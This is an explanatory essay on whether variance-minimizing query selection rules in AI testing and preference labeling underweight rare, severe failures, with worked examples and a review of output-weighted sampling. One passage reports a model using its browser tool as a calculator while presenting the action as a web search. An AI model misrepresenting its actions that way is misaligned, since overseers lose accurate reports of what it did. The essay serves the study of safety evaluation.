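# Do variance-minimizing query selection rules neglect rare, high-stakes model behaviors?

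## Limited questions and rare severe failures

Developers learn how an AI system behaves by having a person judge one of its answers, or by running it on a test case and scoring the result. Each such observation is a *query*. Because queries take time and money, developers often use a statistical procedure, called a *query selection rule*, to score a pool of candidate queries and pick the next one or the next batch. Most of the standard rules come from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with learning as much as possible from a fixed number of observations. They favor the queries that most reduce some measure of uncertainty.

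Choosing queries where uncertainty is greatest is sensible for many purposes. But it might use nearly the whole query budget on common, minor failures and leave few queries for failures that almost never happen but do enormous damage when they do.

### Why queries are scarce

During training, a query is usually a comparison in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, which predicts what people will prefer, and then adjust the AI system until its answers score well on that prediction. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) prices one human-labeled example at about $1.30, so $1,000 buys 769 of them. An AI judge can label an example for a cent or two, and at small budgets the AI-labeled examples produced better models. But they only partly relieve the shortage of human judgement, because their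 benefit leveled off within a few hundred dollars while human examples kept helping. At $13,000, human examples gave better results on general helpfulness for two of three models, though they never did on summarization.

Other estimates are lower but of the same order of magnitude. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a family of reward models, reports paying between $0.10 and $0.70 per comparison. Each comparison took an annotator from ten seconds to five minutes, and the whole effort lasted about nine months. Expert judgement is scarcer. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed about 1,800 answers to people in serious mental distress and agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a single expert's opinion may be wrong.

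Because the number of questions is limited, researchers try to choose comparisons well. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem, because a reward model learns more from some pairs than from others. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) borrowed the format of a Swiss chess tournament and paired answers by an approximate measure of information gain. Their method beat the alternatives they tried when the annotation budget was small.

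The other setting is testing a model after training, where each query is a test run. Runs are expensive when the model works as an agent, taking dozens of steps to carry out a task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, cost $715 to $935, depending on the model. A pass through a related set of 517 tasks cost up to $2,270. Teams repeat such passes after every change to a prompt or a model, often dozens of times in one development cycle.

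Selection rules can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the theory behind computerized exams that adjust to the candidate, using the results of 192 models on 5,255 safety test items. For several safety benchmarks, roughly ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover a model's full score, a reduction of 97–99% in the number of items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports that adaptive testing works on highly varied safety benchmarks.

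Savings of that size do not close the gap between testing and use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. In one of the largest testing efforts on record, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model and counts the misbehavior. Its analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

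### Parameters, variance, prior and posterior

A rule that scores queries by the uncertainty they remove needs a *statistical model*, a formula that gives the probability of each possible result and contains unknown numbers called *parameters*. In a very simple model of testing, every run in a group fails independently with the same probability p, which is the only parameter. The usual model for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a quality score, and these scores are its parameters. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A leads by one point.

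*Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. If a failed run scores 1, a passed run scores 0, and a fraction p of runs fail, the variance is p(1 − p). When half of all runs fail, every result lies 0.5 from the mean and the variance is 0.25. When one run in twenty fails, most results are 0, close to the mean of 0.05, and the variance drops to 0.0475.

An estimate also has a variance, which is the spread of the answers you would get by repeating the whole experiment many times. For an estimate of p from n runs, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. With 100 runs and a true failure rate of 5%, it is 0.000475, so the typical error is about two percentage points. A "variance-minimizing" query selection rule is designed to reduce the variance of estimates or predictions.

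A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes one's beliefs about the parameters before seeing any results, and a *posterior* is that distribution updated with the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's replay method, uses a formula that can serve as a small example. When K out of N responses show misbehavior, the formula estimates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so that the paper's ratios remain usable when a count is zero. This estimate is also the mean of the posterior under one standard prior. It is one half with no data, 5.4% after 100 runs with five failures, and 0.5% after 100 runs with none.

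The variance shrinks along with the estimate. It falls from 0.125 under the prior to about 0.0005 after the five failures and about 0.00005 after the clean record. By this measure, a group that has never failed looks about a tenth as uncertain as one that has failed five times in the same number of runs.

### Three meanings of "rare"

Researchers use "rare" to mean different things. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) divides much of the earlier work by whether an event is rare across the inputs a model receives or across the outputs it might generate. A kind of failure that nobody has yet described is different from both.

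A *rare input* is a situation that seldom arises but in which failure may be likely. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. On a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, an earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standard only 27% of the time. The failure rate in real traffic is lower, because the testers picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026) formalize the idea of a rare input in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They make the model always give its most probable output, so only the input is random, and the failure probability is the probability of drawing an input that triggers the failure. They aim to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. These probabilities depend on the users as well as the model, because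 an attacker or a shift in how people use the product can make the triggering input common.

A *rare output* is a failure that has a small probability each time the model responds, even to the same input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. When the open model Olmo-3-7B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to one of the 313 requests (0.3%). The researchers then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and for 17.9% of the requests at least one answer was harmful. A tester who asked each question once could easily have concluded that the model was safe on nearly all of them. Angell and colleagues also calculate that a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce on average one harmful answer a day.

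The *undescribed failure* has no name and no test of its own. One example is "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. According to OpenAI, this was the most frequent misaligned behavior in the deployments it studied, but there had been no category for it. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught the behavior before release. Such audits can still miss very rare behaviors. Williams and colleagues put the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%, or one response in 33,000.

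### Expected harm

How often a failure happens doesn't indicate how bad it is. *Severity* is the harm a given failure does if it happens once. *Expected harm* is how often a situation arises, times the chance of failure in that situation, times the severity of the failure.

A hypothetical AI assistant receives three kinds of request. Most are ordinary questions. Some require it to use tools, for example to search files or send messages. A few are privileged operations, such as deleting a database, which it carries out with an administrator's rights. The harm units are arbitrary, with one ordinary failure counting as 1.

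| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Chance of failure | Severity | Expected harm per request received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5% | 1 | 0.90 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045 |
| Tool-using | 9.9% | 1% | 10 | 0.099 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.0099 |
| Privileged | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.001 × 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1.0 |

Privileged operations account for about 95% of the total expected harm. In a million requests, the assistant will produce around 45,000 ordinary failures, 990 tool failures, and most likely no privileged failures, since one occurs only every ten million requests. Privileged operations would still carry the most expected harm if they failed one-twentieth as often as the table assumes. However, their ranking depends on the severity figure and on counting one disaster of size 10 million as equal to 10 million trivial failures.

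The failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could describe a rare output, where every privileged request has the same tiny chance of failing, or a rare input, where one particular request in 10,000 fails every time. Expected harm is the same in both cases, but a tester would need to search for them differently.

Real traffic has a similar but less extreme distribution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify nearly a million tool actions by AI agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic adds that a single error among the rare high-risk actions can still have significant consequences.

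### The argument for neglect

The case that uncertainty-reducing rules neglect such failures rests on three premises.

1. **The rules score a query by the uncertainty it removes, not by the harm it helps to avoid.** The best-known criteria, D-, A- and E-optimality and expected information gain, measure how precisely the results will pin down a statistical model's parameters. Cut the severity of a privileged failure from 10 million to 1, and the scores stay the same. A mathematical result points in this direction. Sapsis (2019), in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics*, showed that when the variance of the output is known, commonly used selection criteria ignore the output values observed so far. Whether those values were mild or extreme has no effect on what the criteria select next.

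2. **A query about an unlikely failure removes little uncertainty.** A test of one privileged operation ends in a pass 9,999 times out of 10,000, and someone who already expected a pass learns almost nothing from it. The variance of its result is about 0.0001, against 0.0475 for an ordinary request. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, studied software that learns to find rare kinds of document, and one of the rules they tested makes the preference explicit. It asks people to label the documents whose predicted probability of belonging to the rare kind is closest to 0.5. A document with a predicted probability of 0.0001 goes to the back of the queue.

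3. **A failure that has never appeared in the data does not register as uncertain, so the rule does not correct itself.** A rule can measure uncertainty only through the model it has. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of an image classifier whose training pictures show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. It learns to go by color and labels a white dog a cat, with high confidence. A rule that looks for low confidence will pass over the white dog. Silcock and Löwe describe how this can perpetuate itself. The classifier gives low scores to the kinds of document that its first examples left out, a rule that relies on those scores may never select them, and the next classifier inherits the same gap.

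The conclusion drawn from these premises is that rare severe failures get fewer queries than their expected harm warrants. Indifference to harm alone would not produce this result, since an indifferent rule might still happen to test privileged operations heavily. The low information value of each test is supposed to explain why the rule does not test them heavily, and its blindness to unobserved failures is supposed to explain why more data would not correct the shortfall.

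## What D-, A- and E-optimality and information gain measure

Of the classical criteria, only I-optimality averages over inputs. A situation that arises once in a thousand requests adds almost nothing to an average over requests, so the common claim that all these rules reduce "average uncertainty" wrongly makes neglect sound inevitable. D-, A- and E-optimality and expected information gain contain no term for how often an input arises, and E- and G-optimality are worst-case criteria. In a simple model with one common and one rare feature, most of these criteria give the rare feature half of the budget.

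### The information matrix

Suppose a judge rates each answer on a continuous scale. A *linear model* predicts the rating as a weighted sum plus noise:

y = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … + θₖfₖ(x) + noise

The *features* f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) are numbers that describe query x, for example 1 if the request needs administrator rights and 0 if it doesn't. The unknown parameters θ₁, …, θₖ give the effect of each feature on the rating. The noise has mean zero and the same variance, σ², for every query.

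Each query contributes a matrix, f(x)f(x)ᵀ/σ², where f(x) is the column vector of the query's features. The entry in row i and column j is fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x)/σ². The sum of these matrices over all queries is the information matrix, F.

If two features never occur together, a query about the first adds 1/σ² to the top left entry of F, and a query about the second adds 1/σ² to the bottom right. After six queries about the first and four about the second, F has 6/σ² and 4/σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A query with both features would add 1/σ² to the off-diagonal entries as well as the diagonal ones, because its rating measures only the sum θ₁ + θ₂.

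The inverse, F⁻¹, is the covariance matrix of the least-squares estimate of the parameters. Here its diagonal entries are σ²/6 and σ²/4, the variances of an average of six ratings and an average of four. In a linear model, F does not depend on the true parameter values (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024, *Optimal experimental design*). It does not depend on the ratings either, so a developer can compute the value of a set of queries before paying for any of them.

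F has an inverse only if the queries can distinguish all the parameters. *Towards the D-Optimal Online Experiment Design for Recommender Selection* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from online shopping in which four recommendation systems each show three of six items, and two of the systems show the same three. Trying all four equally often gives the duplicates too many trials and gives too few to the only system that provides any information about items 1 and 2. Since that system always shows those two items together, no number of trials can separate their effects, and F has no inverse. How much a query adds to F depends on what the other queries leave uncertain, and an item's popularity does not affect it.

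The budget n and the noise variance σ² only rescale F. If a design gives query x a share w(x) of the n queries, then F = (n/σ²)M, where M is the sum of w(x)f(x)f(x)ᵀ over the pool. Each classical criterion reduces F⁻¹ to a different single number to minimize.

### D, A and E: the size of the plausible region

The parameter values that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipse around the estimate, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two parameters. Its half-axis lengths are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of F⁻¹. A long axis corresponds to a combination of parameters that the data leave uncertain.

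*D-optimality* minimizes det F⁻¹, the product of the eigenvalues of F⁻¹. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so a D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the region of plausible values. The determinant is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues raised to a power, rather than an ordinary average.

*A-optimality* minimizes tr F⁻¹, the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the variances of the individual parameters. This sum is proportional to the sum of the squared half-axes. Dividing it by k gives the average variance, in which a parameter that matters in one request in a thousand counts as much as one that matters in every request.

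*E-optimality* minimizes the largest eigenvalue of F⁻¹, and therefore the longest axis of the confidence ellipsoid. This limits the uncertainty of the worst-determined combination of parameters, among all combinations whose squared weights sum to one.

The six-and-four split gives σ⁴/24 for D, about 0.42σ² for A and 0.25σ² for E. Five queries about each feature would lower these to σ⁴/25, 0.40σ² and 0.20σ².

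Sagnol (2014), in *Lecture #6 Notes*, treats D-, A- and E-optimality as generalized means of the eigenvalues of M that differ only in their exponent. An exponent of 0 gives the geometric mean and D-optimality, −1 gives the harmonic mean and A-optimality, and minus infinity gives the smallest eigenvalue and E-optimality. The lower the exponent, the more the score depends on the longest axis of the ellipsoid.

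### I and G: the variance of predictions

A developer may care more about the predicted ratings than about the parameters. The variance of the predicted mean rating for input x is f(x)ᵀF⁻¹f(x). Its square root is proportional to the range of predictions as the parameters vary over the ellipsoid, which equals the ellipsoid's width in the direction f(x) times the length of f(x).

*I-optimality*, which some statisticians call V-optimality, minimizes the average of this variance over a chosen set of inputs. If the developer weights inputs by traffic, the criterion is the sum of p(x)f(x)ᵀF⁻¹f(x), where p(x) is the share of traffic with input x. None of the earlier criteria uses traffic. Weighting every input in the pool equally is also a form of I-optimality.

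*G-optimality* minimizes the largest prediction variance, max f(x)ᵀF⁻¹f(x), over all inputs in the domain. A rare input can determine this maximum as easily as a common one. Criteria that use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) fall between the average and the maximum because they average over only the worst fraction.

### Expected information gain

The five criteria so far need no prior. Expected information gain starts from one. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, H = −∫p(θ) log p(θ) dθ, which is low when a distribution concentrates its probability in a small region. Huan and colleagues trace its use as a design criterion to Dennis Lindley's work of 1956. For a design ξ with results y, the formula is:

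EIG(ξ) = H(prior) − average over y of H(posterior given y)

Expected information gain is an average over the query results that the statistical model predicts, not over the inputs that users will send. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that the calculation uses the assumed model twice, first to predict the results and then to update on them. A wrong model can therefore make a query look much more informative than it is.

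In the linear model with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise and a Gaussian prior, the formula simplifies. Let Γ₀ be the prior covariance matrix. The posterior is then also Gaussian, with covariance

Γ₁ = (F + Γ₀⁻¹)⁻¹.

The results y shift the center of the posterior, but they don't appear in Γ₁, so every possible outcome leaves the same amount of uncertainty and there is nothing left to average. The entropy of a Gaussian distribution over k parameters is ½ log((2πe)ᵏ det Γ). Subtracting the posterior entropy from the prior entropy cancels the constants:

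EIG = ½(log det Γ₀ − log det Γ₁)

Because the design cannot change Γ₀, maximizing information gain means minimizing log det Γ₁, a criterion Huan and colleagues call Bayesian D-optimality. It shrinks the volume of the posterior ellipsoid rather than that of the confidence ellipsoid, which ordinary D-optimality shrinks. As data accumulate, F outweighs the prior term and the two criteria converge.

The same algebra gives the gain from one more query, ½ log(1 + f(x)ᵀΓf(x)/σ²), where Γ is the current covariance and f(x)ᵀΓf(x) is the current prediction variance at x. With constant noise, the most informative next query is therefore always the one whose mean rating the model can predict least precisely. *FLEX* (Blanke and Lelarge, 2023) uses a quadratic term of this kind to steer physical systems, such as a pendulum, toward the states that teach a learning algorithm the most.

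Suppose two parameters, one for a common feature and one for a rare feature, each have a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The first query about either feature yields ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of information. After 100 queries about the common feature, another one yields only 0.007 bits. The first query about the rare feature still yields 0.5 bits, about 70 times as much, however small that feature's share of traffic.

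### The equivalence theorem

D-optimality concerns the volume of a region of parameters, and G-optimality concerns the worst prediction. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that they nevertheless lead to the same designs. The theorem has four conditions:

- The k features are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- The possible feature vectors form a compact set (closed and bounded), as those of any finite pool do.
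- The observations are uncorrelated and have the same noise variance.
- A design may use any fractions as its shares, provided they add up to one.

Write d(x) = f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) for the prediction variance at x in units of σ²/n. The theorem says that the following statements are equivalent:

1. The design maximizes det M (D-optimality).
2. The design minimizes the largest d(x) (G-optimality).
3. The largest d(x) equals k, the number of parameters.

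The proof starts with the average of d(x) over the queries in the design, weighted by their shares. This average is always k, because it equals the trace of M⁻¹M, a k-by-k identity matrix, so the largest d(x) can never be below k. Moving a tiny part of the budget to an input x changes log det M at the rate d(x) − k, so the move increases the determinant whenever d(x) exceeds k. A D-optimal design cannot be improved this way, so no d(x) exceeds k and the worst prediction variance is as low as it can be. The converse holds because log det M is a concave function of the design, so a design that no small move improves is the best overall.

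*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes the theorem as connecting optimality in the space of parameters with optimality in the space of observations. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that the theorem also provides a practical test of a proposed design, because checking whether any input has d(x) above k is enough, without comparing the design with every alternative. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to training on preferences, where it guarantees that a suitable G-optimal design exists.

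The third statement gives a useful guarantee for rare inputs. With 20 parameters and 1,000 queries, a D-optimal design keeps the variance of every predicted mean at or below 20σ²/1,000. If the linear model is right, the typical error is then at most 0.14σ for every input in the domain, including inputs that no user has sent yet.

In practice, each query must be run a whole number of times. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that the best designs under the two criteria can then differ, although rounding makes little difference when the budget is large. If the noise varies between inputs, as it does for yes-or-no results, the theorem's equivalence holds only when each prediction variance is measured relative to the noise at that input.

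### One common feature and one rare feature

Privileged operations make up 0.1% of the traffic to the hypothetical assistant from the table of expected harm. If we treat the other 99.9% as a single kind of request and give each kind its own feature, f(x) is (1, 0) for a common request and (0, 1) for a privileged one. The pool contains both kinds. If r is the share of queries that go to privileged operations, M has 1 − r and r on its diagonal.

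D-optimality maximizes r(1 − r), which peaks at r = ½. A-optimality minimizes 1/(1 − r) + 1/r, which is also smallest at r = ½. E- and G-optimality both minimize the larger of 1/(1 − r) and 1/r, which is smallest when the two are equal, again at r = ½. Both prediction variances are then 2, the number of parameters, so the theorem confirms the result for D and G.

I-optimality weighted by traffic minimizes 0.999/(1 − r) + 0.001/r. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the frequencies, so privileged operations receive √0.001/(√0.999 + √0.001), or about 3.1%. *V-optimal designs for heteroscedastic regression* (Wiens and Li, 2013) solves the same minimization for groups that differ in noise instead of frequency, and finds that each group's share is proportional to the square root of its variance.

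Reducing the share of privileged queries to 3.1% makes the estimate of their mean rating less precise. Out of 1,000 queries, the even split assigns 500 to each kind of request and estimates both mean ratings with a typical error of 0.045σ. The traffic-weighted design assigns about 969 to common requests and 31 to privileged operations. The typical error falls to 0.032σ for common requests but rises to 0.18σ for privileged operations, four times the error under the even split.

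Still, even I-optimality, the criterion most open to the charge of neglect, allots 31 queries to the rare feature, 31 times the average number of privileged operations in a random sample of 1,000 requests. A design that copied traffic exactly would have a traffic-weighted average variance of 0.002σ², the same as the even split. The I-optimal design lowers this to about 0.0011σ².

The results change if privileged operations also give a weaker signal. Suppose the rating for these operations moves by only a tenth of a point for each unit of θ₂, so their feature vector is (0, 0.1).

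| Criterion | Share for the rare feature, equal signals | Share when its signal is one-tenth as strong |
|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 50% |
| A | 50% | 91% |
| E | 50% | 99% |
| G | 50% | 50% |
| I, weighted by traffic | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The variance of the estimate of θ₂ is now 100 times as large for the same number of queries. E-optimality equalizes the two parameter variances, which takes 100 rare queries for every common one. A-optimality minimizes 1/(1 − r) + 100/r, so by the square-root rule it takes ten rare queries for every common one. The D-optimal split stays the same because the weaker signal multiplies the determinant of M by 0.01 for every r. G and I don't change because they measure errors in predicted ratings, and the weak signal that makes θ₂ harder to estimate also makes an error in θ₂ affect the rating less.

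The 91% and 99% depend on the units of θ₂, so they are not evidence of caution about rare events. If the developer measured the parameter in rating points, the feature would go back to (0, 1) and both shares to one half. If the signal were ten times as strong as the common feature's instead of one-tenth, A-optimality would give the rare feature 9% and E-optimality 1%. Such changes don't affect D-optimality. Sagnol's one-line proof is that changing the units, or replacing the parameters by any invertible combination of them, multiplies every design's determinant by the same constant.

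Expected information gain is also unaffected by a change of units, but it has a different weakness in this example. With the prior variance of both parameters and the noise variance kept at 1, the prior now implies that mean ratings of privileged operations differ by about 0.1. This is small compared with the noise, so a first query about them yields only 0.007 bits. A rule that always picks the most informative next query would use its first 99 queries on common requests and then split the rest evenly. Privileged operations would get about 45% of 1,000 queries, but at most one of the first 100. This shortfall arises because the prior implies that there is little to learn about privileged operations, not because they are infrequent.

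A developer who finds 3.1% too low can still use the average. *The Statistical Compass* describes *constrained designs*, which optimize one criterion while guaranteeing a minimum performance on another, and *compound designs*, which combine two criteria with weights. Under the usual regularity conditions, varying the weights recovers the efficient constrained designs. In the example with equal signals, a floor of 10% for privileged operations cuts the variance of their predicted rating by more than two-thirds and raises the traffic-weighted average variance by only about 5%.

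### Too many queries for obscure inputs

Information gain about parameters tends to favor obscure inputs, which is almost the reverse of neglecting them. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that this happens because the measure does not account for the input distribution. They tested this on a two-dimensional classification problem with a budget of 50 labels, enlarging the pool from 100 inputs to 100,000, all from the same distribution, and repeating each run 100 times. Larger pools contained more outlying inputs, the rule selected them, and accuracy fell. With the largest pool, the rule did much worse than choosing inputs at random.

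Their alternative measures how much a candidate's label is expected to reveal about the label of another input drawn at random from a target distribution. David MacKay had proposed a related criterion for a fixed set of inputs in 1992. The new rule matched or beat parameter information gain on three standard datasets. Its advantage was clearest when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits.

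Whether such a change helps with rare failures depends on the target distribution. Bickford Smith and colleagues scored the rules by accuracy on typical inputs, so a query about an outlier counted as wasted. A tester who worries about unusual requests might want some of those queries, although an input can be far from the existing data without being dangerous.

In the two-feature example with equal signals, maximizing parameter information gain alternates queries between common and privileged requests from the start. If traffic is the target distribution, the prediction-based rule makes 57 common queries before its first privileged one. In the long run, it divides queries by the same square-root rule as I-optimality. A developer who adopts the prediction-based rule to avoid irrelevant inputs will also query rare inputs less, unless the target distribution gives them more weight than traffic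 does.

### What the even split depends on

The even split requires the pool to include privileged operations, because the criteria can only choose queries from the pool. It also requires constant noise. When each result is a pass or a fail, the noise depends on the failure probability, so the formulas above no longer give the same shares.

The statistical model must also have a separate feature for privileged operations. Huan and colleagues report that for k parameters an optimal design never needs more than k(k + 1)/2 distinct inputs. For 20 parameters the limit is 210, so in a pool of many thousands most inputs may receive no queries. Under the model's assumptions this is harmless, because the chosen inputs are enough to estimate all the parameters, and the parameters determine every prediction.

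Wiens and Li give an extreme example, a model with only one parameter, in which the optimal design allocates the whole budget to the input with the largest ratio of squared signal to noise variance. Suppose the developer had not thought to separate privileged operations from other requests, so that both kinds shared one parameter, and privileged operations had a slightly weaker signal. D-, A-, E-, G- and I-optimality and expected information gain would then all allocate none of the budget to privileged operations.

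## Whether these criteria take consequences into account

The formulas for D-, A-, E-, I- and G-optimality and for expected information gain contain no term for severity, so the first premise of the argument for neglect is literally true. Under the usual assumptions, the rules also don't make up for this indirectly by sending more queries wherever earlier ones revealed serious harm.

### Earlier results leave the next query unchanged

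In a linear model with known noise, how much a query improves precision depends only on the inputs, not on the results. Sapsis worked out what this means when some inputs affect the output far more than others.

Suppose the inputs vary around zero in several independent directions, with variance sᵢ² in direction i, and each query tests one direction. After nᵢ queries in each direction i, the part of the average prediction variance that further queries can reduce is proportional to the sum of sᵢ²/nᵢ. Under I-optimality weighted by traffic, the next query therefore tests the direction with the largest sᵢ²/nᵢ². This score doesn't depend on the observed outputs, so the rule keeps selecting a high-variance direction even after the data show that it has no effect on the output.

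In one of Sapsis's test problems, the output is 0.01x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ has variance 2.0 and x₂ has variance 0.2. More than 99.9% of the variance in the output comes from x₂. But the variance-minimizing rule would use about 76% of its queries on x₁, because it allocates queries in proportion to each input's standard deviation.

Concentrating queries on x₁ is right for someone who wants a low average squared error. If the estimated coefficient of x₁ is off by 0.1, a typical prediction is off by 0.14, whether the true coefficient is 0.01 or 10. The same error in the coefficient of x₂ shifts a typical prediction by only 0.045. The allocation is wrong only if some errors matter more than others, for example because the output measures harm. The rule would then choose the same eleventh query whether a developer's first ten privileged operations had all ended in disaster or had all been harmless.

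Sapsis found nearly the same thing for the mutual information between inputs and outputs. In a Gaussian approximation, past outputs appear only in a term that is the same whichever query comes next, so they have very little influence on which query is chosen.

The result changes somewhat if the noise variance is unknown. The developer must then estimate it from the outputs, and the information score gains a term that grows with the square of the output predicted for the new query. This term is multiplied by α/(1 + α), where α is the strength of the prior, and fitting α to the data drives it toward zero as observations accumulate. Across 400 simulated experiments, treating the noise variance as unknown helped slightly, and only when there were very few samples. Pass-or-fail results are a larger exception because their variance depends on the failure rate. Past results therefore affect the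 next query, although the severity of a failure still doesn't.

### Weighting queries by unusual outputs

Sapsis's remedy starts from a different goal, which is to learn the whole probability distribution of the output, including its tails. He compares the density of the predicted outputs with the density that results from shifting every prediction by its own uncertainty, and measures the difference between their logarithms. On this scale, being wrong by a factor of ten counts equally for a common output and a very rare one. Because the exact calculation is slow, he replaces it with an upper bound that weights the prediction variance at each input by

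w(x) = p(x) / p_μ(μ(x)).

Here p(x) is the density of the input, μ(x) is the predicted output, and p_μ is the density of predicted outputs across all inputs. An input gets a high weight if it is fairly likely to arise and its predicted output is unusual.

Suppose that, in the pool with one common and one privileged kind of request, the model predicts a different level of harm for each kind. With probabilities in place of densities, the privileged kind's weight is 0.001/0.001 = 1, because it makes up 0.1% of both inputs and predicted outputs. The common kind's weight is 0.999/0.999, also 1. Using these weights instead of traffic shares in I-optimality raises the privileged share of the budget from 3.1% to 50%.

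But the share would be 50% whether the predicted harm of a privileged operation were 1,000 or 2, as long as it differed from that of a common request. The weight depends on how rare an output is, so an unusually mild output counts as much as an equally rare severe one. Sapsis's computable version takes size into account, because it approximates 1/p_μ by a constant plus a multiple of the squared distance from the average output. Outputs equally far above and below the average still get the same weight, though he notes that an extra term can make the weight asymmetric.

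In simulations, output weighting usually helped. On the problem where x₂ dominates, Sapsis's weighted rule beat the variance and information rules over 400 runs, and those two did no better than random sampling. With 20 inputs and noisy observations, the weighted rule was about ten times as accurate as the variance rule from the first few samples. On a nonlinear problem in which both inputs had similar variance and similar effects, the weighted and unweighted rules tied.

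Blanchard and Sapsis (2020), in *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the method to more flexible models and ran each test 100 times. One test used an oscillator, a vibrating system pushed by a random force, whose extreme responses come from improbable inputs. Traffic-weighted variance reduction sampled only the center of the input space, where most inputs fall, so it missed the regions that produced the extremes. Unweighted uncertainty sampling covered the space fairly evenly but favored its edges. The output-weighted rules estimated the tail of the distribution most accurately.

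The advantage was less consistent for a model of water flow through a borehole, where one of the two weighted rules only matched its unweighted version. The advantage persisted in a system with 30 inputs, but 27 of those had no effect on the output, and the authors acknowledge that such inputs favor their method. They expect the method to help only if the events of interest are rare and extreme enough.

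Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, call w(x) a "danger score" and combine it with neural networks. Starting from three simulated epidemics, their method needed about 50 more to recover the distribution of infections, including its tail. For rogue waves, they report needing on the order of a hundred samples instead of about ten million. A version with 20 inputs took up to 5,000 samples, and the unweighted rules became less accurate with more data in that version.

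Both groups measured success by the error in the logarithm of the output density, which the weight was derived to reduce. A tester who wants to estimate total harm might see a smaller benefit. In the epidemic test, the method also ignored a region with very high infections because its inputs were so improbable. Pickering and colleagues consider this an advantage because it saves queries. Whether a tester should agree depends on how much harm an outbreak in that region would do, which the danger score doesn't include.

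A more serious problem is that the weight depends on the model's own predictions. Gong and Pan point out in *A generalized likelihood-weighted optimal sampling algorithm for rare-event probability quantification* (2023) that if the model wrongly predicts an ordinary output for a dangerous region, the region gets a low weight and the rule may never explore it. They tested this on 200 randomly generated functions of two inputs, each from 20 different starting samples. In one example, the original rule had not found the function's highest peak after 146 queries.

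The modified rule also takes into account outputs three standard deviations above and below the prediction. It found the same peak within 60 queries, and its final error across all the functions was about a hundredth of the original's. With three inputs, the improvement was about tenfold. The modification works by restoring some of the plain exploration of uncertain regions that output weighting had removed.

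Researchers disagree about what happens when the starting data contain no extreme events. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) argues that active learning then explores at random until it finds one. Pickering and colleagues, however, reached similar accuracy on rogue waves with and without extremes in the starting data. Rogue waves may be a favorable case because similar conditions can produce fairly large waves that guide the search. A failure that occurs only in response to one exact phrase would provide no such guidance.

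### Every measure of uncertainty implies a loss

Decision theory explains why the standard criteria leave severity out, and how to put it in. Let z be the unknown fact, a an action, and ℓ(z, a) the loss from taking that action when z is true. The *generalized entropy* of a set of beliefs is the lowest expected loss that someone with those beliefs can achieve:

h = minimum over a of the average of ℓ(z, a).

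The value of a query is the expected reduction in h. If the action is to guess a number and the loss is squared error, the best guess is the mean and h is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative log probability assigned to the true outcome, the best distribution to state is the one that matches one's actual beliefs, and h is Shannon entropy.

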